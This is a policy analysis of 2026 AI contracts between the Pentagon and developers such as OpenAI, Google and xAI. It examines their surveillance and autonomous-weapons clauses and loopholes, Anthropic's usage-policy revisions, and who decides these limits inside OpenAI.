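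The dispute also caused problems for the Pentagon. Before the ultimatum, the senior official had admitted to Axios that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. In October 2026, eight months after the order to stop using Claude, Toh and Mullins found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. They cited reports that it was relying more on OpenAI but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

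It is harder to tell how much the punishment influenced other developers. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and CCIA, a technology trade association, warned of greater uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A company considering a similar red line now knows that it may be punished as well as lose the sale. But fear of a designation cannot explain every concession. Before the ultimatum, the official told Axios that one of the other three companies had already accepted all lawful purposes and that the remaining two were more flexible than Anthropic.

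## February to August 2026: OpenAI, Google and others agree to all lawful uses

OpenAI accepted all lawful uses of its models more than two weeks before Anthropic's deadline. On 9 February 2026 it announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it would supply the Pentagon with a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work, with safeguards "supporting all lawful uses". It signed a deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

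OpenAI published an excerpt from the classified deal the next day. The company said it had three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions" such as social credit systems. It also said it thought the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

Anthropic had just lost its place at the Pentagon over the first two of those red lines. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, found this "perplexing" and asked in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) why the Pentagon would accept restrictions that it had rejected so angrily from another company. The wording of the restrictions explains much of the Pentagon's decision.

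### The limit on autonomous weapons

The excerpt first lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Those protocols could in theory restrict use more than the law does, but the excerpt doesn't name any.

The Pentagon then agrees not to use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit applies only if another rule already requires human control, so anyone relying on it has to find such a rule.

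Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare (Warren, 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who chooses the area, the type of target and the duration, and then lets the weapon pick individual targets, could plausibly meet that standard. The Pentagon also wrote the directive and can rewrite it. Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to do so and requested the full text of the AI contracts.

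The excerpt treats other high-stakes decisions the same way. The model may not take over a decision that "the same authorities" reserve for a human, but the contract itself reserves none. The excerpt does not mention social credit.

Another sentence requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the Pentagon deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, which implies that such deployments may happen. The requirement addresses Amodei's worry about unreliable models, but the Pentagon would judge whether a system had passed.

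### The surveillance clauses as first signed

The February text required intelligence work involving "private information" to comply with a list of existing authorities:

- the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches
- the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA)
- Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs much intelligence collection
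- Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose

The Pentagon already had to obey all of these. The only apparent addition was a ban on "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", qualified by the words "as consistent with these authorities". Another sentence ruled out domestic law enforcement, except where permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws.

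Laperruque's examples show how much surveillance these authorities have allowed. The government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one section of FISA. Another section lets it collect the communications of thousands of Americans, and possibly millions, without a warrant. Programmes under Executive Order 12333 gathered data on millions of people. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran these programmes, and OpenAI says the NSA cannot use its services under the deal. But the examples show that an agency can claim to comply with everything on the list while conducting what most people would call mass surveillance.

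Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites a source who told The Verge that the military can use OpenAI's technology for anything "technically legal". That fairly describes the February excerpt, because almost every limit in it depended on a rule that existed independently of the contract.

### Why OpenAI thought the limits would hold

OpenAI also addressed the worry that the government could change the rules. It said the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so use of its models must meet the current standards even if those laws or policies change.

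This would prevent Hegseth from loosening the contract by editing a directive. But *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues, from 150 years of Supreme Court precedent, that "lawful purposes" refers to the law at the time of use. On that reading, if a use became legal in 2027, the contract would permit it from then on.

The published wording only partly supports OpenAI. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. The limit on autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. The surveillance clauses give the years the statutes were passed, but Congress has amended them since, and the excerpt does not specify which version applies. An unpublished clause might settle the question. Even if it tied the contract to the 2023 directive, that would preserve only the directive's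 requirement of "appropriate" human judgement.

OpenAI's other arguments depend less on the law. It supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. This is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected or receives its targets before launch, since a model in a data centre could choose the targets and send them. The excerpt does not define "independently direct", so it is unclear whether the term would cover this use.

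OpenAI also runs the safety stack. It promised not to supply models with their "guardrails off" and said it could use classifiers to verify that nobody crossed its red lines. Transformer was sceptical, citing a report in which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute said they could find ways around every system's safeguards. It also doubted that OpenAI would refuse to remove a safeguard after seeing what the Pentagon did to Anthropic. The Pentagon apparently did want a model that refused fewer requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that refers to "minimal refusal rates", though OpenAI says it rejected that wording and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it.

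Finally, OpenAI said that engineers with security clearances would help the government use the models, and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". Transformer accepted that this might give OpenAI a better view of the work than Anthropic had. But OpenAI did not say which requests these people would see, whether they could stop one, or how many of them it would send to the Pentagon, which has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* cites a CNBC report that Altman told employees Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the contract.

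If the government broke the terms, OpenAI said, it could end the contract. It added that it didn't expect this to happen.

The cloud deployment and the safety stack are probably OpenAI's best protections, because they can work even if the Pentagon interprets the law permissively. They are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

### The amendment of 2 March

Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300% in the days after the announcement, and Claude replaced it for a while as the most popular app in the United States, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. Altman tried to answer thousands of questions on X.

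Many critics focused on the records that had worried Amodei, which the government buys from data brokers. The February text covered only "private information", and a government lawyer could argue that records sold on the open market are not private.

OpenAI's staff gave inconsistent answers about bulk data bought from brokers. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, said the agreement did not permit the analysis of such data. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to do this work. But in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had told Congress that it bought bulk smartphone location data and believed it needed no warrant. Mulligan later told Transformer that OpenAI could not "protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets", though she maintained that the contract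 prohibited mass domestic surveillance. She did not respond when Transformer asked where the contract said this.

Altman then approached Emil Michael at the Pentagon to rework the contract. On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI published two additions. The first bans "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and again refers to existing laws. In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, expressly including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

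The two sides had agreed on the language but not yet signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the deal on the Friday and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". But according to an earlier New York Times report quoted by Transformer, people briefed on the talks said Michael had wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing, and that the talks ended over this point. If they were right, the Pentagon demanded this permission from Anthropic on Friday and agreed to do without it from OpenAI on Monday. It may have changed its mind, or it may read OpenAI's clause narrowly.

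### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

OpenAI announced a second concession the same day, saying the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under the contract. Fortune reported that Mulligan also named the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The geospatial agency had shown interest in ChatGPT as early as 2023.

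Laperruque called the exclusion meaningful, since these agencies buy a lot of data and the NSA has a history of legally dubious surveillance. But neither published clause contains it. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that a real restriction would be in the contract, not in a tweet. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, said he did not believe the provision existed, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work on the war in Iran. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, but his reason is sensible.

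OpenAI's descriptions of the exclusion differ slightly. Altman wrote that serving the agencies would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, while OpenAI's website refers to "a new agreement". Neither would necessarily be public. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", so the exclusion may be temporary.

Laperruque asked whether an excluded agency could get another Pentagon office to run a request on its behalf, and what would happen in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff. OpenAI's published text does not answer either question.

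### What "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out

Intelligence agencies often collect large datasets to learn about foreigners, knowing that the data will include Americans. They call the Americans' data "incidental" because collecting it was not their purpose, even though they expected to get it.

Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, and it could argue that it had not intentionally tracked any of them. The civil liberties group EFF called the word "deliberate" a red flag for this reason, and a former Pentagon official told The Intercept that "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card".

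That goes a little too far, because an office that sets out to build profiles of people in Ohio cannot easily call the result incidental, and after 2 March it would have trouble defending the project under the contract. The two words matter most for mixed data, where an office has a foreign purpose but can predict that it will also get information about Americans. "Knowingly" would have covered such cases much more clearly.

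The word "surveillance" causes a separate problem. Laperruque explains that the government has long used it to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds, so by that definition an analyst who looks up an American in an existing database is not conducting surveillance. OpenAI has a decent answer, because the new clause covers the "use" of bought data as well as its procurement, and the word "use" would add little if the ban applied only to collection. "Tracking" and "monitoring" might also apply to searches, but the published text defines neither. The clause also states what the Pentagon "understands" the ban to mean instead of simply stating a ban.

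### The location data example

Suppose a Pentagon security office, which is not an intelligence agency, buys six months of phone location records from a broker. The records cover people who live near an army base in Texas. The office asks OpenAI's model to find phones that repeatedly pass the base at night and to work out where else they go. The answers would reveal where some people live, worship and see a doctor.

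| Question | Text of 27 February | With the additions of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Is buying the data lawful? | The government has acted as if it is | No change |
| Do the limits cover bought data? | Only if it counts as "private information" | Yes, expressly |
| What must the office avoid? | "Unconstrained" monitoring | "Deliberate" tracking, surveillance or monitoring |
| Is the request allowed? | Probably | Probably not |

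Under the February text, the office would start from the general permission for lawful purposes. Whether authorities can lawfully buy commercial data of this kind is not fully settled. Fortune reported that current US law allows it, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant, and Laperruque notes that no independent court has decided whether buying the data avoids that requirement. Without such a ruling, the Pentagon would rely on its own lawyers.

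The office could then argue that the data was not private because anyone could buy it. It could also say that its monitoring was not "unconstrained", since it had a written purpose and planned to delete the records after a year. If the monitoring counted as security work and not an "intelligence activity", the requirement to comply with the listed authorities might not apply. Barak said the agreement already prohibited this sort of analysis, but it is hard to see which published words did so.

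The March additions remove most of these arguments. The data is commercially acquired, a trail of someone's movements is identifiable, and following particular phones for six months is tracking in the ordinary sense. The office also chose the area because it wanted to know about the people there.

Small changes to the facts could reverse the result. If the office bought records for all of North America to study a foreign smuggling network, the records would include Americans only incidentally, and the model could probably search for patterns across the whole set. The result might also change if the office asked only which roads were busiest at night, without singling out any phone. Some people living near the base, such as foreign students, are probably not "U.S. persons", so the clause might not protect them even in the original case.

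OpenAI's classifiers would then have to recognise the problem, but a table of coordinates does not show who owns the phones or why the office bought the records. If OpenAI objected, the Pentagon could reply that its tracking was incidental, and nothing in the published text gives either side the authority to settle the dispute.

### Google's reported terms

Google amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April to make its Gemini models available on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware. The next day, Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relayed The Information's report that the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". A source confirmed to Axios that the deal permits all lawful use.

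In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google acknowledged providing AI services for classified projects and said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of suppliers. It did not publish any of the contract, so everything known about the contract's limits comes from The Information's report and the outlets that repeated it.

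Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* paraphrases the reported limit, under which Google's AI "shouldn't be used" for mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The last phrase may apply only to weapons or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the Pentagon could use the AI for domestic mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight and control.

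Google reportedly has no right to veto a use, but it could still have a claim for breach of contract afterwards if the Pentagon violated a binding limit. Alex Turner, then still at Google DeepMind, wrote that the deal contained "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Engadget's paraphrase is at least consistent with this, because contracts usually use "shall not" for an obligation and "should not" for a recommendation. If Turner is right, the Pentagon could ignore the limit without breaking the contract.

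Google promised to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. This is the clearest reported difference from OpenAI, which could at least try to use its classifiers to enforce a limit when the wording fails to. Google appears to have given up that option as well as the veto.

### Eight suppliers and very little text

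On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with seven companies, as PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* reported, and it later added Oracle to the press release. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX was on the list because it now includes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. Reflection had not yet publicly released a model, according to Warren.

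The press release permits "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. It does not mention weapons or surveillance, or any limit apart from the law.

xAI's terms are the least visible of those held by the large model developers. It agreed in December 2025 to put Grok on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform (Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*). By 23 February 2026 it had a deal for classified systems, four days before OpenAI's. Tom's Hardware groups it with OpenAI and Google as having granted broad access. Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has announced a red line in that contract, so there may not be one.

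| Supplier | Permitted use | Known limits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Clauses on autonomous weapons and surveillance; intelligence agencies excluded | Published excerpt, but only company statements for the exclusion |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Statement on surveillance and autonomous weapons, possibly not binding | Press reports |
| xAI, within SpaceX | "Lawful operational use" | None disclosed | Pentagon press release |
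| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | "Lawful operational use" | None disclosed | Pentagon press release |

Outsiders cannot tell how similar the contracts are. Built In described Google's contract language as similar to OpenAI's and xAI's, while Axios wrote that Google's contract was reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, but the Pentagon has not said whether it did.

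In her letter of 6 July, Warren asked Hegseth whether the eight contracts were identical and how xAI's February terms differed from the later ones. She also asked whether OpenAI's contract on 1 May still had the wording of 28 February. OpenAI had announced a change on 2 March, so the wording should have been different, but her question also covers unannounced changes. By early December 2026, OpenAI had announced no other amendment. This is weak evidence that the terms have stayed the same, because contract amendments are often private.

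### Grok and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

On 31 August the Pentagon added Grok and a version of ChatGPT called ChatGPT Mil to its GenAI.mil platform, which had offered only Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Department of War said about 1.7 million of more than three million personnel had used the platform by then.

GenAI.mil is for sensitive but unclassified information, at Impact Level 5. The Department of War described ChatGPT Mil as a tool for documents, planning, logistics and administration, and one person at OpenAI gave filling in travel forms as an example. Few people would object to most of this work, which is much milder than targeting.

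But commercial location data is usually unclassified too, so the security office in Texas could keep its records on an unclassified system and query a model on GenAI.mil. OpenAI announced its red lines and the March additions as terms of the classified deal, and in its February post about GenAI.mil it mentioned only safeguards "supporting all lawful uses". The additions may also cover GenAI.mil, since OpenAI's Pentagon work grew out of a single agreement in 2025, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has said so.

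Access to several models can also make one developer's limits less effective. If ChatGPT refuses the office's request, the same employee can try Grok. A limit in OpenAI's contract applies to OpenAI's models alone, so it prevents the analysis only if the other suppliers have similar limits. The Pentagon has a separate, good reason to want several models, because the leading developer changes so often. Michael called its earlier reliance on a single one a mistake.

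Michael made that remark in September, when he also told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved from Claude to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports him saying that the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier. He claimed that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both.

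Palantir also made the system through which Claude had reportedly proposed targets in Iran. If OpenAI's models now do similar work, the clause on autonomous weapons probably doesn't prohibit it. A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve is not independently directing a weapon, even if the officer approves the whole list in a minute.

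## August 2025 and October 2026: Anthropic rewrites its public rules with a month's notice

Anthropic rewrote its public usage policy shortly before its dispute with the Pentagon began, and again while the two sides were still in court. It announced the first revision on 15 August 2025, with 31 days' notice, and the second on 8 October 2026, with 35 days' notice. The public rules on weapons and surveillance mostly became stricter, even though Anthropic offered the Pentagon far looser terms between the two revisions.

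The table compares the main clauses of the three versions.

| | From 6 June 2024 | From 15 September 2025 | From 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing them | Also names high-yield explosives, weapons of mass destruction and "delivery processes" | Also names targeting software and armed drones, but bans only illegal sales |
| Tracking without consent | Covers location, emotional state and communication | Same | Covers location, biometrics, movements, online activity, communications and associations, including in old data |
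| Surveillance tools | Bans a few kinds, such as emotion recognition | Same approach | Bans work on any tool designed for the prohibited surveillance |
| Police work | Banned, apart from office work and some data analysis | Banned for listed purposes, or if it harms people's liberty or rights | Also bans suggesting whom to investigate, charge or arrest |
| Government exceptions | Possible | Possible | Possible |

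### The police rules that supposedly stayed the same

Anthropic summarised the first revision in a post, *Usage policy update* (2025). The company said the exceptions in its old rules on law enforcement had sometimes made it hard to understand what was permitted. It said it had clarified the language and that the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited".

The new wording did change what was allowed. The 2024 policy banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", however harmless, apart from office work and some data analysis, mainly to find missing people. The 2025 policy replaced this general ban with a ban on particular purposes and on any police application that "violates or impairs" people's liberty or human rights. The heading changed from "Law Enforcement" to "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes", the phrase Gizmodo quoted.

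Suppose a detective photographs the marks on a broken door and asks Claude what kind of tool made them. The 2024 policy prohibited this because it was neither office work nor part of a search for a missing person. The 2025 policy allowed it because answering would not involve tracking anyone or infringing anyone's rights.

Anthropic may have rewritten the rule to match what its staff already allowed, including requests like the detective's. If so, for more than a year the published rule had been stricter than the one staff applied, and police forces that took the published rule literally had gone without a tool they could have used.

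The 2026 revision restored some strictness. It prohibits users from making "or suggest[ing]" decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute or sentence someone. The detective can still ask about the tool marks, but can't ask which of three suspects to arrest. The 2024 and 2025 versions had prohibited "determinations" in criminal justice and gave parole and sentencing as examples, so that clause arguably didn't cover suggesting an arrest.

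It is unclear whether Anthropic's current policy allows searches for missing people. The 2024 policy expressly allowed them, including in trafficking cases. The current policy does not list them among the activities it still permits, and it bans tracking a person without consent, even by analysing old data. A kidnapped teenager cannot give consent, so a police force that reads only the current policy could reasonably conclude that the search is forbidden. Anthropic presumably doesn't want to stop such searches, and in 2025 it said it would continue to support the analytical uses it already permitted.

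Anthropic narrowed two other bans in the same section between the 2024 and 2026 versions. It used to prohibit any scoring of people for trustworthiness or social behaviour, but now prohibits it only "without notification or their consent", so telling people about the score may be enough. It also now allows emotion recognition for "medical or safety reasons", an exception that a border agency would probably claim.

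### The weapons change missing from the 2025 summary

The August 2025 post covered cyber attacks, political content, law enforcement and consumer products in fields such as finance and employment, but did not mention weapons. In *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, Roth (2025) compared the old and new policies for The Verge and found that Anthropic had added an explicit ban on developing high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

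Anthropic probably considered the new wording too minor to mention, since the old ban on designing weapons already covered a nerve agent or a nuclear bomb. It had little reason to hide the change, which made the company look more careful, and it said that its post summarised only "some of the changes".

But ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a record from a site that tracks companies' terms, shows that besides the listed weapons, the clause also banned designing "weaponization and delivery processes" and evading the regulations on acquiring weapons. A drone maker would care much more about delivery processes than about nuclear weapons, and it would not have learned from Anthropic's summary that the clause covered them.

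### Weapons software and armed drones

The 2026 summary did cover weapons. According to InternetUA's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026), Anthropic explained that the ban extends to the software and components that make weapons work, and to arming drones and other autonomous vehicles. The policy itself now names several activities that the earlier versions did not:

- developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement"
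- mounting weapons on drones, vehicles or other unmanned platforms
- testing weapons, or converting ordinary hardware into them
- planning the deployment of explosive devices or of biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons

Anthropic said most of the revision was meant "to clarify existing rules", and that it had drawn on new patterns of misuse in weapons development and surveillance. The company had found several attempts to use Claude to build guidance or control software for weapons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), which relayed a report in The Verge. A month before the revision, Trevithick (2026) had described such misuse in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, based on Anthropic's threat report. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* reported on work towards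 drones that choose their targets and detonate without a human in the loop.

For people who build weapons, "clarify" is a fair description of the new wording. Anthropic already banned the design of weapons and of "other systems designed to cause harm", and it is hard to describe a missile's guidance software as anything else. The main effect of the change is that an engineer can no longer argue that software alone isn't a weapon.

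The word "operate" makes a bigger difference. The 2024 clause covered making and selling weapons but not using them, and the 2025 additions concerned development and acquisition. An army that used Claude to run a targeting system someone else had built could have argued that it hadn't designed anything, although it would still have had to show that it wasn't breaking the separate ban on facilitating violence. The analyst who wants a model to rank several hundred possible targets would now find it very hard to defend the request under the public policy.

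The revision also affects unarmed military drones. If Claude steers a drone without human approval in a place where people may be present, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The drone must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. This last requirement is sensible for a delivery drone, but an army may want a reconnaissance drone to continue its mission when an enemy jams the signal.

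### Tracking people and building the tools

The old tracking rule covered a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication". The new one drops emotional state, which has its own rule, and adds biometrics, movements, online activities and associations. It also covers the person's property.

The most important addition is probably "analysis of previously collected data". Under the old wording, an agency could have argued that tracking meant following someone live and that searching a database of past movements was research. The new text rules out that argument. The Pentagon office that wanted to follow phones near a Texas army base would break this rule even if the phones belonged to foreign students, whom OpenAI's contract probably doesn't protect. The policy still permits "aggregated or anonymized analysis", so the office could study which roads were busiest at night.

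The general ban on improving surveillance tools is new. Earlier versions covered only certain systems, such as those that infer emotions or sort people by race. A contractor who used Claude to write code for a phone-tracking product could have said that the customer did the tracking. Now the contractor breaks the policy too, if the product is "designed for" a prohibited use. That wording doesn't cover general-purpose software. A database that can search any kind of record isn't designed for surveillance, even if a police force buys it only for that purpose.

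"Battlefield management" is the oldest of these terms. It was already in Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, and Anthropic has kept it in every revision since. The policy still lists it as an example of tracking people without consent, which is odd because armies mostly use battlefield management systems to track units, including their own, and don't usually seek consent to track an enemy. Adding "property" may extend the ban to vehicles and equipment, but Anthropic still hasn't explained what "battlefield management" covers.

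### What defence firms may do

The 2026 policy adds that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", as long as the use itself complies. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* listed this addition among the main changes.

A missile manufacturer can therefore be an ordinary Claude customer. Its accountants can use the model for payroll and its lawyers can use it to review an office lease, but its engineers can't use it to design the missile or write the guidance software. This is consistent with the 2024 policy, which never banned the arms industry as such, though a cautious compliance officer might have thought it did.

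Weapons manufacturers also gained more freedom to use Claude in sales. In 2024 Anthropic prohibited users from marketing or distributing weapons, even legally. The 2026 policy prohibits only illegally acquiring, selling or transferring them. A manufacturer with the necessary licences can now apparently have Claude write a brochure for a missile, provided that Claude does not help design the missile.

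Some work is harder to classify, such as scheduling steel deliveries to a missile factory. This looks like ordinary logistics, but the policy bans using Claude to "produce" weapons, and the factory can't produce them without steel. The new sentence doesn't help, because it only repeats that the use must comply with the rest of the policy.

### Why the stricter text may not apply to agencies

The clause that permits special contracts for "certain governmental customers" has the same wording in the 2024 and 2026 policies. Anthropic tightened other rules but did not limit the exceptions it can make to them, so it could still approve targeting software for a government agency.

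Anthropic's public and private terms can differ sharply, as its rules on hacking show. In September 2025 the company added a section to its public policy against breaking into computer systems. By January 2026, according to the California court, its separate policy for national security customers allowed offensive cyber operations. A reader of the public policy would have seen the rules get stricter and had no way of knowing that some agencies had permission to hack.

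The exceptions are for governments, so a defence contractor with an ordinary commercial account has to follow the public policy even if its final customer is an army. The new clauses on weapons software therefore probably matter most to start-ups and freelancers who build military products without a government contract that covers their use of Claude.

The new rules may not have applied on 12 November even to some agencies that had no exception, because agencies that buy through Carahsoft can often stay on the older version during a current order.

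### What a month's notice achieved

The notice gave customers time to adapt. The day after the 2026 announcement, Cornelißen published *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026), a guide for German product teams that explained, for example, why software that analyses employees' messages might now need attention. Cornelißen accepted that Anthropic considered most of the changes clarifications, but pointed out that a client or legal department can hold a company to a rule once it is explicit.

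The month's notice also gave journalists time to read the text. Roth's comparison appeared a month before the 2025 weapons clause took effect. When OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, the first press report came two days later.

There is no sign that Anthropic invited public comments on either draft. In 2025 it promised to keep working with policymakers, experts and civil society groups to evaluate its policies, and in 2026 it mentioned feedback from customers. It did not say whom it had consulted or what they had recommended. People could write to the company, but Anthropic had already set the date when each policy would take effect and had not promised to consider objections before then.

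The 2026 text apparently did not change during the notice period. The policy now in force has the same tracking language that Cornelißen quoted on 9 October and the same opening that Anthropic published that week. Rijo (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, that the rules applied from that day, as planned.

Perhaps nobody objected strongly enough. Much of the coverage focused on a new ban on "sustained and needless" abuse of Claude, which IT之家 and InternetUA both put in their headlines. Cornelißen called the ban the least important part for companies building products. Rijo, writing for marketers, concentrated on fake websites but also noted that Anthropic had lifted its blanket ban on personalised appeals to voters.

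A month's notice gives customers time to change their products and reporters time to compare the old and new policies. It is less useful to someone who wants to change the rule, because Anthropic publishes the text after making its decision. Anthropic also gives this notice only for changes to the public policy, not for new government exceptions.

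## Who makes the decision inside each company

The usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not name the people who decide their contents. Company filings and legal agreements show who controls each company as a whole, and news reports occasionally show someone using that control. For most of the changes since 2024, the public record identifies only the executive who announced them. A board may still have discussed a change, since boards rarely publish their minutes. The absence of a board from the record is therefore much weaker evidence that it had no role than a document that puts the decision outside its powers.

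### OpenAI's executives

Sam Altman clearly led OpenAI's Pentagon agreement of February 2026. He announced it, renegotiated its surveillance terms and later publicly admitted that rushing it was a mistake, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems*. Fortune (2026) reported that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and her colleague Katrina Mulligan spoke to staff about the deal.

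In its written account, OpenAI made the decision sound less hurried. It said it had at first stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, and had been working hard to prepare them. Both versions could be true, because the engineering may have taken months and the contract a few days. OpenAI also said it wanted to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and the AI companies. That was a political judgement about another company's dispute, and one might expect a board to discuss it, but OpenAI did not mention its board or any committee.

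OpenAI said the Pentagon planned to set up a working group of leaders from the AI companies, cloud providers and the department's staff. OpenAI expected the group to discuss privacy and new AI capabilities. The group might influence future limits, but it would include only the suppliers and the Pentagon, with no outside members.

Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in late November that Zier is now in charge of OpenAI's limits on military use of its AI. It is still unclear whether she can approve or refuse a government's request herself, or whether Altman has to agree.

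### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

Two bodies could in principle overrule OpenAI's executives. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. OpenAI originally wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

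A memorandum signed by the California Attorney General and OpenAI sets out the foundation's powers (California Attorney General, 2025). Only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision, including changing its mission, selling material assets and amending its corporate governance guidelines. Usage policies and government contracts are not on the list. OpenAI could therefore delete another ban, or sign another all-lawful-purposes clause, without asking the foundation's board, unless the matter counts as a safety or security issue.

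The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. Under the memorandum, the committee will have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can stop the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When directors decide a safety or security issue, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits.

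Much therefore depends on whether a military contract is a safety matter. There is a decent argument that it is, at least in part, because putting a model on a classified network is a form of deployment, and OpenAI itself presented the cloud-only arrangement, the classifiers and the cleared researchers as protections against misuse. If that is right, the committee could have demanded changes to the February agreement, and the directors weren't allowed to take the Pentagon's money into account. The opposing argument is that the committee is responsible for the model's safety, whereas whether an army may use a well-behaved model to rank targets concerns the customer's conduct.

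OpenAI has not published its own interpretation. It also has not released the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit of the restructuring by two advocacy groups that had opposed it.

| | Deletion of the military ban, January 2024 | Pentagon agreement, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | No public record of his part in the decision | Announced the deal and renegotiated part of it |
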